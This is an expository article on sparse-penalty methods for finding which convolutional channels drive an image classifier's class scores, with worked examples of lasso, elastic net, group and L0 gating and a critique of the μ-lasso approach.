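# Sparse penalties for finding the feature channels behind a neural network's class decisions

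## Channels, class scores and what it means for a channel to matter

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as sheep, goat or banana. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute these scores through hundreds or thousands of intermediate measurements of visual patterns, called channels. The network learns the patterns by training on labelled images. Sparse channel selection is one way to explain the network's decisions. Researchers learn a weight for each channel under a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then present the channels with nonzero weights as the ones that matter to a class. But papers on the subject use "matter" in several senses, and a channel can matter in one sense but not another.

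### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's own weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the pattern that the weights encode. A rectifier (ReLU) then turns negative results into zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the whole step as

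$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centred at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. Fix $k$ and let the position run over the image, and the result is a grid of activations. That grid is one channel. A layer with 512 filters outputs 512 of them.

The next layer takes this stack as input, as the first layer took the three colours, and each of its filters spans all the channels in the stack. Channels deep in the network can therefore respond to composite patterns. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, mention dog heads and bicycle wheels, in contrast to the textures and simple shapes of lower layers. Terms vary between papers. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls a filter a "kernel" and its output a "feature map", while other papers call the same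 object a "unit", a "neuron" or a "feature".

Two networks recur in this field. VGG16, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), starts with 64 channels and widens to 512 in its last convolutional layer. ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), ends with 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 activations each. Both classify images from ImageNet-1k, a 2012 dataset with over a million training images and 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and environments (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). Newer architectures work at a similar scale. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 neurons in its final layer (*What is Missing?*, 2026).

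### From a channel to a class score

A 7 × 7 channel holds 49 numbers. Global average pooling, which Lin and colleagues proposed, replaces them with their mean. The pooled activation keeps how strongly the pattern appeared over the image as a whole and loses where it appeared. In ResNet-50, pooling turns the last 2,048 channels into 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer turns those into 1,000 class scores. For class $c$ the score is

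$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the pooled activation of channel $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is that channel's weight for the class, and $b_c$ is a constant, the bias. A last step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The formula has small variants. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pool by summing the activations where others average them, a difference of a constant factor that the weights can absorb, and they set the bias to zero.

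Take a layer with only four channels, no bias, and a class "sheep". On one photograph the pooled activations are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0, and the weights for sheep are 1.5, −0.4, 0.2 and 3.0. The score is

$$(1.5 \times 2.0) + (-0.4 \times 0.5) + (0.2 \times 1.0) + (3.0 \times 0) = 3.0 - 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.0$$

Judging by weight alone would identify the wrong channel here. The fourth channel has by far the largest weight but adds nothing to the score, because its pattern does not occur in this photograph. The first channel, with half that weight, contributes as much as the entire score.

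With 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, the real table of weights has about two million entries, too many to read, which is the practical reason to want a short list. VGG16 has no such table. Its last convolutional layer feeds a max-pooling step, which leaves 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, and these pass through three fully connected layers with rectifiers in between. No single weight links one of the 512 channels to "sheep", so any number given for that link has to be estimated rather than read from the network.

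### Association, contribution and removal

The loosest sense of "matter" is association: the channel's activation predicts the class. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, measure it as the Pearson correlation, over the training images, between a channel's pooled activation and a label that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues correlate the activation with the probability that the network itself assigns to the class, which ties the measure to the network's behaviour and not to the labels. A third measure, class selectivity, comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*:

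$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the channel's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. A channel that averages 0.9 on sheep and 0.1 on the other classes scores 0.8.

None of these measures accounts for how the channel affects the score. A channel that responds to grass can predict the label "sheep" well, because photographs of sheep tend to contain grass, even if the final layer gives that channel a weight of zero for sheep. Conversely, a channel with the same activation on every image cannot predict the label, but it can still add a large fixed amount to a score.

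The second sense is contribution, which is the channel's weight times its activation, or its term in the sum. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for a single image and a single class. Contributions can be positive or negative. In the example, the second channel is active and lowers the score for sheep by 0.2.

The third sense is the removal effect, the change in the output when someone switches the channel off. Switching it off is called ablation. Morcos and colleagues do it by clamping a whole channel to a fixed value; Zhou and colleagues set the filter's weights and bias to zero, so that it has no part in the prediction for any image. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, write the effect as

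$$|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x;\, a_k \leftarrow 0)|$$

the absolute difference between the network's response to image $x$ with the channel intact and its response with the channel at zero. Their name for it is "marginal contribution", which invites confusion with the second sense, and the absolute value hides whether the channel was helping or hurting.

In a linear layer, contribution and removal effect are the same number, up to that absolute value. Setting $z_k$ to zero removes only the term $w_{c,k} z_k$ from the sum, so removing the first channel lowers the score for sheep by exactly 3.0. The two numbers can differ if the replacement value is not zero. If the fourth channel has a mean of 0.4 over the dataset and is set to that mean instead, the score rises from 3.0 to 4.2. Relative to an average image, the absence of the pattern was lowering the score for sheep. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert,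 Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats the manner of removal as one of three choices behind every explanation of this kind, along with which behaviour of the model to explain and how to summarise each feature's influence.

The choice of behaviour has consequences even in a four-channel example. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the gap between scores decides the outcome. Let the rival class "goat" have weights 1.4, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.

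| Channel | Pooled activation | Contribution to sheep | Contribution to goat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The sheep score is 0.6 higher than the goat score. Removing the first channel lowers the scores to 0 for sheep and −0.4 for goat, so sheep still wins. Removing the third channel, which looked negligible, lowers sheep to 2.8 and raises goat to 2.9, so goat wins. Perhaps the first channel detects wool-coloured fur and the third a sheep's muzzle. Geng and colleagues account for effects like the third channel's by adding each channel's contribution to all the class scores at once and checking which class has the highest score.

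When non-linear layers follow the channel, contribution and removal effect can part. There is no longer a fixed weight to multiply by. A common substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in the activation; Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe activation times gradient as one way to measure contributions in hidden layers. In a linear layer the gradient is the weight, and the old definition returns. Further back it holds only locally. Consider a score that depends on two channels through a rectifier:

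$$s = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - z_1 - z_2)$$

With both activations at 1, the score is 1. A tiny change in either channel doesn't change the score, so activation times gradient assigns zero to each. Removing either channel alone also leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Removing both takes the score to 0. Integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues use as their standard method, averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and it assigns 0.5 to each channel. These two values add up to the score, as the method is designed to ensure, but neither matches the effect of ablating a single channel, because ablation and integrated gradients measure different things.

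### One image or a whole class

In a linear layer, a channel's weight for a class is the same for every image, while its activation depends on the image. The channel's contribution is the product of the two, so it is specific to one image. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes the same split for concepts, which are directions in the space of channels. A concept's contribution is a factor that is constant across images times a factor specific to the image. The paper measures the image-specific factor against an artificial baseline on which the network is highly uncertain.

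Explanations are usually called local if they account for one decision and global if they describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *CHIP* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2019) calls these "instance" and "general" interpretation and describes a trade-off between them, since knowledge drawn from many images is more stable but only instance interpretation explains a given prediction. Its method learns channel weights from a large dataset and then applies them to the activations of a single image.

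A channel's contribution to a class can be measured by averaging its contributions to the class score over images of that class. Suppose the fourth channel responds to curled horns, which appear in one sheep photograph in ten, and its activation there is 4.0. It contributes 12.0 to the score in those photographs and nothing in the others, so its class average is 1.2. It belongs on a list of channels that matter to sheep, but not in the explanation of the hornless animal in the worked example. The effect of removing a channel can also be measured by class. Zhou and colleagues ablate one channel, run the validation images through the network, and record the loss of accuracy for each class and overall. Accuracy is a coarser measure than the score because it can change only when the winning class changes for some image.

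### The selection problem

Methods for sparse channel selection differ in many details but share a form. They look for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \;\; \text{mismatch}(\text{target},\, \text{output}(w)) \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(w)$$

The first term grows as the weighted channels' output moves further from some target. The second grows with the number of non-zero weights or with their magnitude. $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two terms, and a larger value gives a shorter list of channels but a worse match to the target. Counting the non-zero weights is the most direct measure of size, but it turns the problem into a search over subsets, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 channels out of 512. The common replacement is the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

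Some papers set a limit instead of adding a penalty. Khakzar and colleagues examine a pruning objective that keeps the response to one image as close as possible to the original while leaving at most a set number of neurons switched on. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) limits the sum of absolute weights for each class.

The target deserves as much attention as the penalty, because it determines which sense of "matter" the weights can reflect. With the true labels as the target, a method gives weight to channels that predict the class, whether or not the network relies on them, so the weights reflect association between channel and class. If the target is instead the network's own output while some channels are turned off, the weights carry information about the effect of removing channels. A good fit to either target does not establish that the resulting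 list of channels is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed.

The weights can go in four places. One is a regression outside the network. This surrogate model takes recorded channel responses as inputs and leaves the network unchanged. Oramas and colleagues fit their regression to the true labels, with channels from nearly all layers as candidates. Cui and colleagues switch off random subsets of channels in one layer and fit their regression to the network's resulting predictions.

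Each gate inside the network multiplies one channel's output. The original weights stay frozen, and the signal continues through all the later layers, including the rectifiers. The 2020 survey describes a version by Wang and colleagues that learns a separate set of non-negative gates for every image, requiring the network to make the same prediction with most gates near zero.

A researcher can also replace the final layer. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer, keep the extractor, and fit a new, sparse decision layer on its outputs. The new layer's nonzero weights then determine the classifications, in place of the original final layer.

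Finally, sparsity can be encouraged while training the whole network. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) adds a matrix of gates between filters and classes and encourages it to be sparse, so that filters specialise. Norrenbrock and colleagues choose a small set of channels, use discrete optimisation to assign typically five to each class, and then retrain the extractor with that assignment fixed. A follow-up, *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), starts from such a network and splits each channel that responds to unrelated patterns into separate concepts. Retraining changes the channels as well as their weights, so the short list of channels describes the retrained network, not the original.

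## How a sparse penalty sets channel weights to zero

The penalty produces zeros by the same arithmetic in all four places, and a single weight is enough to show how. Let $b$ be the weight that fits the target best without any penalty. Moving to some other value $w$ worsens the fit by half the squared distance, and the L1 penalty adds a cost proportional to the weight's size:

$$\tfrac12 (w-b)^2 + \lambda\,|w|$$

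Regression on one channel reduces to exactly this problem if the channel is standardised, meaning shifted to mean zero and rescaled to a fixed spread. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, solve it by cases. Suppose $b$ is positive. For positive $w$ the derivative is $w - b + \lambda$, which equals zero at $w = b - \lambda$. That is the answer as long as $b$ is larger than $\lambda$. If $b$ is smaller, the total cost rises as soon as $w$ leaves zero in either direction, so the minimum sits at zero exactly. Negative $b$ gives the mirror image. The combined rule is called soft thresholding:

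$$w = \text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

The absolute-value penalty produces zeros because it has a corner at zero. Just beside zero its slope is still $\lambda$, so a weight leaves zero only if doing so improves the fit at a faster rate than $\lambda$. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, has no corner. Its slope, $\lambda w$, shrinks to zero with the weight, so even a tiny $b$ outweighs it. The minimum is at $b/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $b$ is zero.

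If several standardised channels are uncorrelated over the images, each weight has its own separate problem of this kind. Take four such channels and $\lambda = 0.6$:

| Channel | No penalty | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 |

The L1 penalty reduces each weight by up to 0.6, which sets two of them to zero. The squared penalty divides each weight by 1.6. This shrinks the first channel's weight more than the L1 penalty does, but sets no weight to zero.

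Channels in a real layer are correlated, so the best value for one weight depends on the others. Friedman and colleagues therefore adjust one weight at a time. For each channel, they subtract the other channels' predictions from the target, find the weight that best fits the remainder, and soft-threshold it. They cycle through the channels until the weights stop changing. On a medical dataset with 442 observations and ten predictors, this took 14 steps.

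Training by gradient descent also needs a way to handle the penalty's corner at zero. Wong and colleagues point out that the standard optimisers in deep-learning libraries cope badly with it and have to lower the learning rate gradually to zero. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) instead follow each gradient step with a soft-thresholding step, which sets weights to exactly zero during training.

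### Limits, paths and the choice of λ

The limit that Oramas and colleagues place on the sum of absolute weights works as a budget $\mu$, and the task is to find the best fit within it:

$$\min_w \;\text{mismatch}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |w_k| \le \mu$$

For linear regression, this form has the same solutions as the penalty. According to Friedman and colleagues, the weights that are optimal at a given $\lambda$ are also optimal under a budget equal to the sum of their absolute values. In the example, that sum is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. A budget of 4.5 or more would have no effect, because the unpenalised weights already satisfy it.

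The conversion between penalty and budget depends on the data, as *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO* (Schmelzer and Hastie, 2026) emphasises, which matters when several classes share one penalty or budget. Suppose a second class has unpenalised weights half as large: 1.5, 0.4, −0.25 and 0.1. A penalty of 0.6 leaves it with one channel, but a budget of 2.6 leaves it with all four, because the absolute values of the weights sum to only 2.25. So the number of channels listed for a class can depend on whether the researcher chose a penalty or a budget.

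The solutions form a path as $\lambda$ falls from a high value. In the example, every weight is zero while $\lambda$ is 3.0 or more. Channel 1's weight becomes nonzero below 3.0, channel 2's below 0.8, channel 3's below 0.5 and channel 4's below 0.2, and each weight then grows linearly as $\lambda$ falls further. Statisticians call linear regression with an L1 penalty the lasso, and its path consists of straight segments even when the predictors are correlated. Efron and colleagues gave an algorithm in *Least Angle Regression* for following the path from each corner, where two segments meet, to the next. Schmelzer and Hastie show that a method Harry Markowitz published in 1956 for choosing investment portfolios traces the same path.

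When channels are correlated, a non-zero weight can return to zero as $\lambda$ decreases, which Schmelzer and Hastie include among the events that can end a segment. A channel on the short list at a high $\lambda$ may therefore be missing from the longer list at a lower one.

The straight segments also depend on how the researcher measures the fit. The *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004) attributes them to combining a piecewise quadratic fit term with a piecewise linear penalty. The logistic loss, common in classification, is not quadratic, so its paths curve and researchers compute them on a grid of $\lambda$ values. Wong and colleagues start at the smallest $\lambda$ that sets every weight to zero and go down through 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, to a thousandth of the starting value. They use each solution as the starting point for the next.

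A path gives lists of many lengths, and choosing one means choosing $\lambda$. The usual method is cross-validation: fit the weights on part of the data, measure the error on the rest, repeat with other splits, and take the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error. *Fractional ridge regression* describes another rule, used in the GLMNET software, which takes the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. Wong and colleagues accept a larger loss and choose the sparsest model within 5% of the best validation accuracy. Because all these rules are based on predictive performance, the length of the list depends on the researcher's tolerance for error as well as on the network. A list of 20 channels therefore doesn't show that the class needs 20 channels.

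### Elastic net and group penalties

The elastic net uses both penalties at once, $\lambda_1 |w| + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2} w^2$. For a single standardised channel the solution is soft thresholding followed by division:

$$w = \frac{\text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda_1,\, 0)}{1+\lambda_2}$$

With both strengths at 0.6, the four weights become 1.5, 0.125, 0 and 0. The same two weights are zero as before, so for uncorrelated channels the squared term only shrinks the nonzero weights further. Wong and colleagues include the squared term when fitting their sparse layers because it guarantees a unique solution and selects highly correlated channels together.

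A group penalty removes several weights at once. One natural group is all the weights that link a channel to the different classes. The grouped lasso adds $\lambda$ times the length of the group's weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If $b$ is now the vector of unpenalised weights, the solution in the simplest case is

$$w = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert b \rVert},\, 0\right) b$$

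A channel with weights 3 and 4 for two classes has a weight vector of length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. At $\lambda = 1$ the group penalty shrinks both weights by a fifth, to 2.4 and 3.2, and at $\lambda = 5$ it sets both to zero. Without the square root, this would be an ordinary squared penalty, which has no corner at zero and so shrinks weights without setting them to zero. An L1 penalty on individual weights gives each class its own list of channels, whereas the group penalty gives one list for all classes.

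The corner makes gradient training difficult here too. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) avoids it by writing each group of weights as a vector multiplied by one or more extra factors and replacing the original penalty with a smooth one. A single weight shows why this can work. If we write $w = uv$ and penalise $\tfrac12(u^2 + v^2)$, the smallest penalty for a given $w$ is $|w|$, reached when $|u| = |v|$. The squared penalties on the factors therefore act as an L1 penalty on their product.

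### Counting channels with random gates

An L0 penalty penalizes the number of non-zero weights. For a single weight, keeping it at $b$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and setting it to zero adds $\tfrac12 b^2$, so the weight stays at $b$ if $|b|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.18$ the threshold is 0.6, and the four weights become 3.0, 0.8, 0 and 0. The L0 penalty keeps the same two channels as the L1 penalty but leaves their weights unchanged.

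When channels are correlated, finding the exact solution again requires searching over subsets, which is NP-hard. For many years, statisticians considered this problem unsolvable beyond about 30 variables, according to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017). Newer solvers can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables, but they are for linear regression, not for gates deep inside a network.

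Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, make the count trainable by making the gates random. If each gate is open with some probability, the expected number of open gates is the sum of the probabilities, and that sum changes smoothly. The remaining obstacle is the fit term, because a gate that is only ever 0 or 1 passes no gradient back to its probability. Their answer is the hard-concrete gate, which can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. Each gate has one learned number, $a$ (their $\log \alpha$). On every pass through the network, a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 sets the gate's value:

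$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a}{2/3}\right), \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second step stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off the ends, so that values near either end land on 0 or 1 exactly. With $a = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.05$ closes the gate, 0.6 gives about 0.68, and 0.95 opens it fully. The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities:

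$$P(g > 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(a - \tfrac23 \log \tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right) \approx \text{sigmoid}(a + 1.6)$$

At $a = 0$, the gate is open on 83% of training passes. After training, there is no noise, so $s$ is $\text{sigmoid}(a)$. The gate is then always zero when $a$ is below about −2.4, even though gates in that range were open on up to 31% of training passes. The final number of open gates can therefore differ from the number expected during training.

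For convolutional layers, Louizos and colleagues use one gate per feature map, so each gate controls one channel. They tested this on a small digit-recognition network with 20 and 50 channels in its two convolutional layers, training gates and weights together. With one $\lambda$ throughout, all 20 channels remained in the first layer and 25 in the second, at an error of 0.9%. With stronger penalties on the convolutional layers, 9 and 18 remained, at an error of 1.0%. The single $\lambda$ removed fewer channels because the penalty depends on the number of parameters, and a convolutional filter has few, so closing its gate lowers the penalty only slightly. A penalty meant to produce a short list of channels should probably be the same for every gate.

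*DPMA* (2026), on compressing large models, and *CLOSURE* (2026), on detecting anomalies in time series, still use hard-concrete gates with the original constants. *CLOSURE* also cautions that the probability that a gate is open does not measure confidence that the connection is real, and that an open gate can still multiply a coefficient of zero. Both cautions apply equally to channels.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set inside a deep network. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with such gates and varied $\lambda$ over several orders of magnitude. The share kept stayed above 80% and then dropped abruptly below 40%. They replaced the penalty with a limit on the expected share of open gates. Training raises $\lambda$ while the share is over the limit and resets it to zero once the share is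 within it. This method reliably hit the target shares. Unlike linear regression, where the fit term is convex, a deep network may also have limits that no fixed $\lambda$ can match.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The L1 penalty also distorts the weights it keeps. In the example, channel 1 lost a fifth of its weight and channel 2 lost three quarters, so the first weight went from not quite four times the second to twelve times. Ranking channels by their penalised weights, or reading those weights as contributions, therefore underrates the weaker channels that remain.

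Refitting the selected channels without the penalty removes the shrinkage it caused. If the channels are uncorrelated, this restores the weights to 3.0 and 0.8. The relaxed lasso instead takes a weighted average of the penalised and refitted weights, which gives 2.7 and 0.5 when the two are weighted equally.

Full refitting can predict worse than keeping some shrinkage, because shrinkage makes weights less sensitive to noise in the data. In simulations, Hastie and colleagues found that the plain lasso generally predicted better than exact subset selection when noise was high and worse when it was low. The relaxed lasso did about as well as the better of the two in both settings. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still uses the relaxed lasso as the main benchmark among methods that correct for shrinkage. A regression fitted to a network's own score has no labelling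 noise, so it may be closer to the low-noise case, but any part of the score that a linear model cannot express will behave much like noise.

The same problem occurs in sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an L1 penalty biases the active features downward and distorts the reconstructed activations. One remedy is the gated autoencoder, in which a penalised part determines which features are active and an unpenalised part sets their size.

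### Dependence on units

The second side effect is easier to miss. For a single centred channel that has not been rescaled, with activations $x$ over the images and target $y$, the L1 solution is

$$w = \frac{\text{sign}(x^T y)\,\max(|x^T y| - \lambda,\, 0)}{x^T x}$$

Rescaling a channel's activations doesn't change the information in them, but it can change whether the channel's weight is zero. Dividing the first channel's activations by 10 lowers $x^T y$ from 3.0 to 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the strongest of the four channels gets a weight of zero. Multiplying the third channel's activations by 10 changes $x^T y$ from −0.5 to −5.0, so that channel now gets a nonzero weight, equivalent to −0.44 in the old units.

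Standardising the activations is the usual remedy in regression, and Wong and colleagues standardise their features. But the choice of scaling can change which weights the lasso sets to zero. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to the same datasets after dividing each feature either by its standard deviation or by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under the first scaling all had weights of zero under the second.

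Standardising reduces the penalty's bias against rare features but does not remove it. Consider a pattern that is either present or absent, and uncorrelated with the others. If it is present in a share $q$ of the images, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or 0.3 for one image in ten and 0.5 for one in two. After standardising, the rarer pattern needs an effect 1.7 times as large as the common one to keep a nonzero weight under the same penalty. Without rescaling, it would need an effect 2.8 times as large. Dividing by the variance instead removes the bias but makes the estimated weights noisier.

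The problem is worse inside a network, because training can change the scale of each channel. If training multiplies a channel by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, every class score stays the same, because a rectifier passes the factor of 10 through unchanged. An L1 penalty on those weights, however, falls to a tenth of its value. Ye and colleagues show that in a stack of linear layers with a penalty on every second layer, such rescaling can make the penalty arbitrarily small without setting any weight to zero.

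Ye and colleagues instead penalise the scale used in batch normalisation, a step in many networks that standardises each channel and then multiplies it by a learned scale. Because the scale always multiplies a standardised quantity, its size is comparable from layer to layer. If the next layer is normalised too, rescaling that layer's weights has no effect on the output. A scale of zero turns the channel into a constant, which the next layer can absorb. On a 101-layer ResNet, they kept 39% of the parameters, while the error on ImageNet rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. The relative sizes of the scales and weights still affected training. Before they began, they multiplied the scales by 0.01 and the next layer's weights by 100, which left the network's output unchanged but let scales reach zero much sooner.

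Autoencoder researchers had the same problem. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses a "reparameterisation-invariant" L1 penalty, which multiplies each activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. Scaling an activation down and its weight vector up by the same factor therefore leaves the penalty unchanged.

A gate on a frozen network has no units. It leaves the channel unchanged at 1 and removes it at 0, whether typical activations are 0.1 or 100, so the gates don't need to be standardised. This is only true while the other weights are frozen. If they can train, a gate can fall to 0.1 while the outgoing weights grow tenfold, which lowers the penalty without changing what the network computes. *Binary Stochastic Filtering* (Trelin and Procházka, 2020) raises this objection to L1 penalties on features in deep networks. It uses random gates that are either on or off, and penalises the probability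 of being on. Later layers cannot compensate for a gate that is off, because it leaves no signal to amplify.

A gate between 0 and 1 has no sign, so unlike a regression weight, it doesn't show whether more of the pattern goes with a higher or a lower target. A channel may stay open because it holds down the score of a rival class. An L1 penalty also shrinks gates, just as it shrinks regression weights. If the surviving gates settle at 0.7, the gated network runs on weaker channels than the original did. The counterpart of refitting a regression is to set those gates back to 1 and check that the decision still holds.

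## Sparse regression from channels to classes

Two methods put the sparse weights in a regression outside the network. The μ-lasso, by Oramas and colleagues, fits the true labels, while CHIP ("channel-wise disentangled interpretation"), by Cui and colleagues, fits the network's own output with random channels turned off.

### Predicting the labels with the μ-lasso

Oramas and colleagues describe each image with one number per channel, the L2 norm of the channel's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). Like a pooled activation, this number keeps the strength of the response but not its position. A neuron in a fully connected layer counts as a channel with a single activation. They then divide each layer's numbers by their sum, so that every layer adds up to one, and join the layers into one long vector. They leave out only the last layers, whose outputs represent the classes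 themselves.

The vectors for all $N$ training images form the columns of a matrix $X$. A second matrix $L$ holds the labels, with a 1 where an image belongs to a class and a 0 elsewhere. The weights solve

$$\min_W \; \lVert X^T W - L^T \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu \;\text{ for every class } j$$

The first expression is the sum of squared errors over all images and classes, and $w_j$ is the column of weights for class $j$. Each class has its own column and its own limit, so the problem splits into one regression per class. In the regression for sheep, the target is 1 for every sheep photograph and 0 for every other.

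Oramas and colleagues set $\mu = 10$ for all their datasets in the 2019 revision. This limit is tight because of how the responses are scaled. Suppose a channel produces 5% of its layer's total response on a sheep photograph, which is a strong response in a layer of 256 channels, where an even share would be about 0.4%. Even if the channel gets all the weight that $\mu$ allows, its prediction is only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, where the label is 1. The regression can still rank images well without predicting values close to the labels. Oramas and colleagues measure this ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher prediction than a random image from outside it. They find that a low $\mu$ already gives good values.

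The scaling can also put channels in wide layers at a disadvantage. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, an even share of the response is 0.02% per neuron, so a neuron there needs a larger weight than a channel in a narrow layer to have the same effect, unless the layer's response is concentrated in a few neurons.

To explain a single decision, Oramas and colleagues multiply the predicted class's weights by the image's responses, channel by channel. The channels with the largest products become the explanation. For each of these channels, they draw a heatmap by guided backpropagation, which passes the channel's activations backwards through the network to the pixels. To show what a channel generally responds to, they average the 100 image patches that activate it most. For ImageNet's cat breeds and species, these averages show the dark head of a Siamese cat, the nose and mouth of a cougar, and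 the fur patterns of jaguars and leopards.

### Which channels the regression selects

The number of selected channels varied between datasets even though $\mu$ was the same for all of them. The regression kept 46 channels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and 92 on 13 classes of cat from ImageNet. It kept 104 on the full ImageNet and 248 on a set of fashion photographs. When only convolutional layers were candidates, the four counts ranged from 28 to 180, and the count for cats rose to 101.

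An earlier version of the paper reported 9,985 channels for the full ImageNet at $\mu = 5$. A larger limit should admit more channels, so the counting method probably differs between the two versions. The earlier figure is about ten channels for each of the 1,000 classes, which suggests that each channel was counted once for every class that used it. The distinction matters when these figures are cited as evidence that a network relies on few channels, because ten channels per class can still add up to a large part of the network.

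When candidates come from different layers, the same filter's output can also enter the regression several times in nearly identical form, and small differences then determine which copy gets the weight. The ImageNet experiments used VGG-F, which is smaller than VGG16 and has five convolutional layers. Oramas and colleagues count 15, evidently including the rectifying, normalising and pooling steps between them.

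A regression on all layers at once also does not account for later layers building on earlier ones. For example, a channel in the second layer might respond to stripes, and a channel in the fifth layer might combine stripes with a horse-like outline. The later channel predicts "zebra" better, and once it is in the regression the stripe channel adds little, so the stripe channel's weight will probably be zero. But the later channel would not work without the stripe channel. The zero weight means that the stripe channel's information is available elsewhere, and does not show that the network can do without the channel. The same effect may help explain why most of the channels selected on the full ImageNet came from fully connected layers, which are closest to the output.

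The fashion photographs show how easy it is to go from finding that a channel predicts a class to claiming that the network relies on it. The task is to name which of 12 cities each of 12,000 images comes from, and most of the images show one person. In a survey, 123 people were right about 12% of the time, against about 8% for guessing, and the network did far better. Oramas and colleagues looked at the selected channels to find out how. For Los Angeles and Miami they found channels that respond to bare legs and skin colour, and for Melbourne they found a link with green, which they attributed to vegetation. They conclude that the network uses clothing, hair and background. That may well be true, but the regression would also select a green channel for Melbourne if later layers ignored it, as long as photographs from Melbourne contained more green than others.

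### Removing the selected channels

The regression alone cannot show whether the network uses the selected channels, but Oramas and colleagues provide some evidence from ablation. They set the selected channels to zero inside the network and measured mean classification accuracy. Accuracy dropped more than when they removed randomly chosen channels from the same layers. Removing channels selected from the whole network caused a larger drop than removing channels selected from convolutional layers alone. The paper plots these drops as curves but gives no percentages.

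In the earlier version, they removed channels in decreasing order of relevance. As a control, they also removed channels at random, which had almost no effect on accuracy when averaged over ten trials.

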